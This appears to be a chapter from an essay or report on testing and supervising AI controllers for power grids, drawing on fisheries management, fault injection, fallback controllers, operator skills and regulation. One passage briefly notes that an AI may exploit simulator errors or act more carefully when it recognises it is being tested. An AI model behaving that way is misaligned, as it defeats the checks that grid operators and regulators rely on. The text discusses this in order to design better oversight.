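One way to guard against both errors is to choose the option with the *least worst regret*. The regret of an option is how much more it costs, in a given future, than the best option for that future would have cost. Suppose a country is deciding how much generating capacity to buy for the winter, and the costs below include the harm from any shortages:

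| Purchase | Cost in a mild winter | Cost in a harsh winter | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Medium | 18 | 40 | 10 |
| Large | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Under a worst-case objective, planners choose the large purchase because it never costs more than 30. Under least worst regret, they choose the medium one because the 20 wasted on a large purchase in a mild winter also counts. Least worst regret requires no probabilities, but the result depends on which winters the planners include.

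NESO uses this method to recommend how much capacity Britain should buy. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which reviews these recommendations, reports that NESO added a risk premium to the result in 2025 and 2026. The panel supported both premiums, though it called the first ad hoc.

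## Testing and supervising an AI controller for resilience

Any method of choosing a reserve relies on a model of the system, and that model can be wrong. Canada, for example, overfished its northern cod for years because of errors in its stock estimates. Scientists who advise on whaling and fishing now often test a catch rule in simulation before anyone uses it, a practice called *management strategy evaluation*. They look for a rule that works acceptably under every model they can't rule out, even if another rule would do better under the most likely model.

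### Testing one rule against several models

The procedure has five steps:

1. Scientists write several models of the stock that fit the records about equally well. One might assume fast growth, another slow growth, and another that surveys overcount the fish.
2. From each model they generate the data a manager would see, such as a survey with errors in it, and hide the true size of the stock.
3. The rule under test sets a catch from those data. The simulation removes that catch from the true stock, and the cycle repeats for decades.
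4. They repeat the whole run hundreds of times with different good and bad years.
5. They report several results, such as the average catch, how much it varies and the lowest stock reached. Managers then choose a rule.

The example fish stock shows why the last step often favours a cautious rule. The table gives the long-run yearly catch in kilotonnes, with the stock size in brackets. It starts from a stock of 500 kilotonnes and leaves out random variation.

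| Model | Fixed quota of 96 | 20% of the estimated stock | 15% of the estimated stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.4, accurate surveys | 96 (600) | 100 (500) | 94 (625) |
| *r* = 0.3, accurate surveys | Collapse | 67 (333) | 75 (500) |
| *r* = 0.4, surveys 50% too high | 96 (600) | 75 (250) | 98 (438) |
| *r* = 0.3, surveys 50% too high | Collapse | Collapse | 56 (250) |

A controller that relied only on the top row would take 20%. Taking 15% reduces the catch by 6% if the top row is right, but it is the only one of the three rules that keeps the stock alive in all four cases. The 15% rule isn't safe in general, because the result depends on which models people accept as plausible. If someone added a model with an *r* of 0.2 and surveys 50% too high, the 15% rule would destroy the stock too.

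### The whaling commission's procedure

From 1975 the International Whaling Commission set catches with a rule that required knowing each stock's maximum sustainable yield and how far the stock was from the size that produces it. Scientists could seldom agree on either. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and its scientists spent much of the next decade on a replacement rule. Five teams each proposed one, and the scientists simulated the proposals over 100 years. Some trials included sudden die-offs or biased surveys, and in others the true past catches were twice the recorded ones.

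The rule they chose needs only past catches and estimates of whale numbers, with the uncertainty of each estimate. It allows no catch from a stock below 54% of its estimated unexploited size. A less certain estimate generally leads to a lower catch limit, and the limit shrinks if nobody does a new survey for several years, so whalers would have a reason to pay for good data.

The trials with false catch records were well chosen. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed well over 100,000 whales without reporting them.

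The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial catch, because the suspension is still in force. Norway uses a version for minke whales, but its whalers usually take far fewer than their quota. The evidence for this rule therefore comes mostly from the simulations. Southern bluefin tuna are a better practical test. The countries that fish them adopted a simulation-tested rule in 2011, when the spawning stock was at roughly 5% of its unfished size, and later estimates put it above 20%. These countries had also cut catches shortly before adopting the rule, so the recovery was not due to the rule alone.

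### The same steps for a grid controller

For a power grid, the rival models should differ on the points engineers have not confirmed. Engineers could build one model in which every power station controls voltage as the rules require, another in which a quarter of them do not, and a third in which rooftop solar systems disconnect in large blocks. They would then connect the AI controller itself, not a simplified copy, to each simulation and give it the late, missing and wrong readings it would get in practice. They would record the cost, the unserved demand, the smallest safety margin in each region and how often a person had to step in.

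Tests should also run a simple rule, such as keeping a fixed power reserve, through the same cases as the AI. If the AI runs the grid for 5% less than the rule under the expected model, but causes a regional blackout under another model where the rule prevents one, managers can see what they would risk to save 5%.

Simulation would mislead more easily for an AI controller than for a whale catch rule. A catch rule is applied at most once a year, so simulating a century takes at most 100 decisions, while a controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions in one year. Engineers will be tempted to simulate only the dangerous hours, and could then miss a margin that shrinks slowly over ordinary ones. A catch formula also stays the same until someone changes it, but a supplier may update an AI model every few months, and test results apply only to the version tested.

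Power companies react to how a grid controller behaves. If generators learn that it always buys reserve power at 6 p.m., they can raise their prices at 5:55. An AI trained in a simulator may also have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, so it needs to be tested in one that other people built. Using several simulators doesn't protect against a mistake they all share. A capable language model might also recognise that it is being tested and act more carefully than it would on the real grid.

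For these reasons, a controller that passes in simulation should still move to the real system in stages. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, recommends this for AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Operators would try the AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems that include real hardware but serve no customers, and only then in production.

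### Policies as experiments

Managers can learn some things only from the real system. *Adaptive management*, which Holling and colleagues proposed in 1978, means carrying out policies as experiments. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, distinguished an active form, in which managers deliberately vary a policy to see how the ecosystem responds, from a passive form, in which they rely on analysing past records. The passive form is cheaper and faster, but it rarely lets managers separate the effect of their policy from other changes.

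Many buyers of AI would make a mistake that Lee described, crediting the controller for a return to normal. Managers usually act after an extreme year, and an ordinary year usually follows, whatever they do. Suppose a utility averages 100 hours of outages a year and buys an AI controller after a year with 140. If outages then fall to 100, the controller may have had no effect.

An experiment needs a clear hypothesis, a comparison that controls for other causes, and repetition. A utility with 20 similar districts could have its AI keep a larger voltage margin in ten of them, chosen at random, and compare outages after a year. If outages average 100 hours per district and typically vary by 20 hours, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 9 hours. A true improvement of 10 hours would be too small to establish by scientific standards, but the districts with the larger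 margin would still have fewer outage hours about 87% of the time. Lee points out that public decisions usually require only that a conclusion be "more likely than not". That standard seems sufficient for a setting that engineers can change back the next year.

Lee, who had tried to use adaptive management when he was a decision-maker, judged that by 1999 it had been far more influential as an idea than in practice. It is often slow and expensive. Organisations reward managers for pursuing a goal steadily, but an experiment may reveal that the policy doesn't work or whose interests it serves. This may partly explain why, as Holling and Meffe observed, agencies stop monitoring after an early success. Lee concluded that managers should begin an experiment only after the disputing parties have agreed which questions it should answer.

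An AI controller could make such experiments cheaper, because it can follow a randomised schedule exactly and log every action. The question of who bears the risk would remain. A utility that discovered a thin margin would also create evidence that its regulator or a litigant could use against it, so regulators who want these experiments may have to promise not to punish utilities for the results.

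### Disturbing a live system on purpose

Grid engineers already test live power systems by deliberately disturbing them. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage network in the north-western United States, has a 1,400-megawatt resistor at Chief Joseph Dam. In tests, it connects the resistor for half a second, and engineers across western North America measure how the resulting oscillations die away. The resistor draws as much power as a big power station produces, but each test uses only about 0.2 megawatt-hours and the disturbance ends by itself.

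Computing companies go further and deliberately cause faults in running systems, a practice called *fault injection*. Around 2010, Netflix built a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In a more careful version, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many videos start each second. They send a small share of users to servers with a deliberate fault and an equal share to servers without one, then compare the two groups. The test stops if the measure drops too far.

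Tests on a small share of users can miss the failures that matter most for resilience. Retries kept the simulated server overloaded even though its normal load was only half its capacity. A test that made only 1% of clients retry would raise the load to at most 52.5% of capacity, which wouldn't overload the server. Netflix therefore also rehearses losing a whole region of data centres. It says those rehearsals spared it most of the disruption when part of Amazon's cloud failed in September 2015.

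Deliberately disturbing live infrastructure to test it seems acceptable when operators can stop the test before harm develops and the system would cope even if the model were badly wrong. For example, if engineers calculate a margin of 200 MW, a 20 MW test is still safe if the true margin is only 40 MW. The result should also be able to change a decision, since otherwise people bear the risk for nothing. A failed test might only interrupt a film for one person but kill a patient on a ventilator, so anyone who could lose service should have agreed to the test or be easy to compensate.

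Small disturbances can't reveal where the threshold is, and no responsible operator would cross it deliberately to find out, so large shocks must be tested only in simulation. Managers can sometimes experiment on the real system by changing it in the safer direction. For example, cutting a fishery's catch for a few years shows how fast the stock can grow, and it puts the fleet's income at risk rather than the fish.

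Engineers should inject faults into the AI as well as the grid, for example by freezing a sensor's reading or delaying the AI's commands. Switching the AI off is probably the most useful test.

### What has to keep working without the AI

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed running a complex controller alongside a simple, well-understood one that takes over when the complex one fails or gets too close to a limit. Sharma and Pursiainen cite newer technical documents from the standards body ISO that take a similar approach. One covers non-AI safety functions for equipment that an AI controls, and another covers how to hand over control and check that the handover works.

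A backup helps only if it can handle the state in which the AI leaves the system. The example town that needs 150 MW saves $1,500 an hour by using its two power lines more fully, which it can do because the controller can raise local generation within five minutes of a line failure. If the AI is unavailable 1% of the time and a line fails every eight months, a line will fail while the AI is unavailable about once in 67 years, provided the two are independent. But if the line failure also cuts the AI's power or data connection, this will happen every eight months.

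This is a realistic worry. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky 2026), an agenda for AI in critical infrastructure from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, stresses that AI needs the same power, water and telecommunications that it is starting to manage. The town can keep the saving if a simple automatic switch beside the local station can start the station in time. If the backup is a crew that needs 20 minutes, the AI should not use the lines that way, however well it performs.

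Separation limits how far a failure spreads. Operators can design a grid to split into *islands*, areas that can each run alone for a while. But the Iberian grid still collapsed after it lost its connection to the rest of Europe and became an island, because separation didn't correct its voltage. Each island needs its own generation, voltage control, communications and backup controller. The areas should normally stay connected so they can share power during ordinary shortages. Islands are also useful for updating AI models. If a utility installs a new version in one of ten areas and waits a month before installing it in the others, a bad update endangers a tenth of its customers.

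Buying from several suppliers, the usual answer to algorithmic monoculture, protects less than it seems to. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem hard. Two AI models trained on much the same data could well be more alike than those programs were. A backup that works by a different method, such as a fixed rule with its own sensors, is probably a better source of response diversity than a second AI.

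### Operators who can still take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation removes the routine cases operators used to practise on and leaves them with the rare and difficult ones. If an operator used to handle 200 disturbances a year and an AI now handles 99% of them, the operator handles only two a year.

The best evidence on which skills people lose when they rely on automation comes from other professions. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014, varying the level of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even though many rarely did so. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who had stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed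 to keep these thinking skills better.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported something similar for AI among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

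Neither study involved a control room, and a grid operator's job may be more like the pilots' thinking tasks than their hand flying. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may weaken the manual skills infrastructure staff need when it fails, but presents this as a risk, not a finding. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. That result is worrying, but it isn't evidence that AI caused the problem, because many plants have relied on ordinary automation for decades and some probably could never run by hand.

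Practice is the obvious remedy. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including voltage readings and their own senses. Operators could also run the system without the AI on a regular schedule, which would test the backup as well as give them practice. If that costs the example town $1,500 an hour, four hours a month would cost $72,000 a year.

Drills are useful only if there are still staff to train. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, warns that training and career pipelines for essential work could collapse if employers and governments assume that permanent automation is imminent. A utility that stops hiring junior operators saves money immediately but will lack senior ones a decade later. Skilled staff are a form of slack, so a manager whose objective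 is to cut costs will tend to cut them like any other idle reserve.

### What official bodies ask for

The Carnegie agenda of 3 December 2026 is a set of proposals with no legal force. Pendleton and colleagues argue that utilities are repeating what they did in the 1990s, when they connected their systems to the internet and then spent decades fighting the resulting attacks. They expect AI to displace workers and leave people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course, so they want safeguards now, before changes become too expensive. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November, also urges the US government to make operational resilience a central objective of its AI security policy. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and is mainly about cyberattacks, a narrower concern than a controller using up its own margin.

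On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. According to Utility Dive, they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will judge against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that reports are due twice a year and must state what kind of model each utility uses. The regulators named "functional brittleness" among the risks, so they have considered at least part of the ecologists' concern. Neither account mentions a duty to disclose what each system maximises.

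In its voluntary guidance, CISA asks operators to set thresholds at which a plant goes back to a system without AI, to ensure that people or traditional automation can take over, and to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for this equipment. In the guidance's worked example, an AI predicts generator failures, and success means 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. Less downtime improves reliability, but the only risk the example lists is replacing parts too early. A system that skipped maintenance and missed a rare, serious fault could meet all three targets for years.

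The EU's AI Act is the only one of these that imposes binding duties on the design of the AI itself. It requires documentation, robustness, monitoring after sale and incident reports for high-risk systems, and requires the people overseeing those systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for critical infrastructure, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

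The Act requires the AI system, rather than the infrastructure it controls, to be resilient to errors and faults within the system or its surroundings. It classes infrastructure AI as high-risk only when the AI is a safety component, which the preamble describes as a system that protects the infrastructure but is not needed for it to function, such as a water pressure monitor. An AI that schedules power stations at the lowest cost might therefore fall outside the high-risk class, although its choices determine how much margin the grid has.

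A separate EU directive from 2022 comes closer to what the ecologists wanted. It requires operators of critical infrastructure, whatever technology they use, to take measures to resist and recover from disruptions, but it does not specify what objective an AI controller should pursue.

None of these laws, orders and guidelines requires resilience as an AI controller's objective. They put safeguards around whatever objective the operator chooses, which will often be efficiency. That can be acceptable if a well-chosen hard constraint limits the controller, as N-1 does on power grids. But the AI-specific safeguards mostly deal with an AI that breaks down, gets hacked or makes errors. The reservoir controller that ends every dry season with exactly 20 days' supply has none of these problems and could pass every check. New York's commission could partly address this in its next round of reports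 by asking each utility what its AI systems maximise, what minimum margin they must keep, and who chose that minimum.
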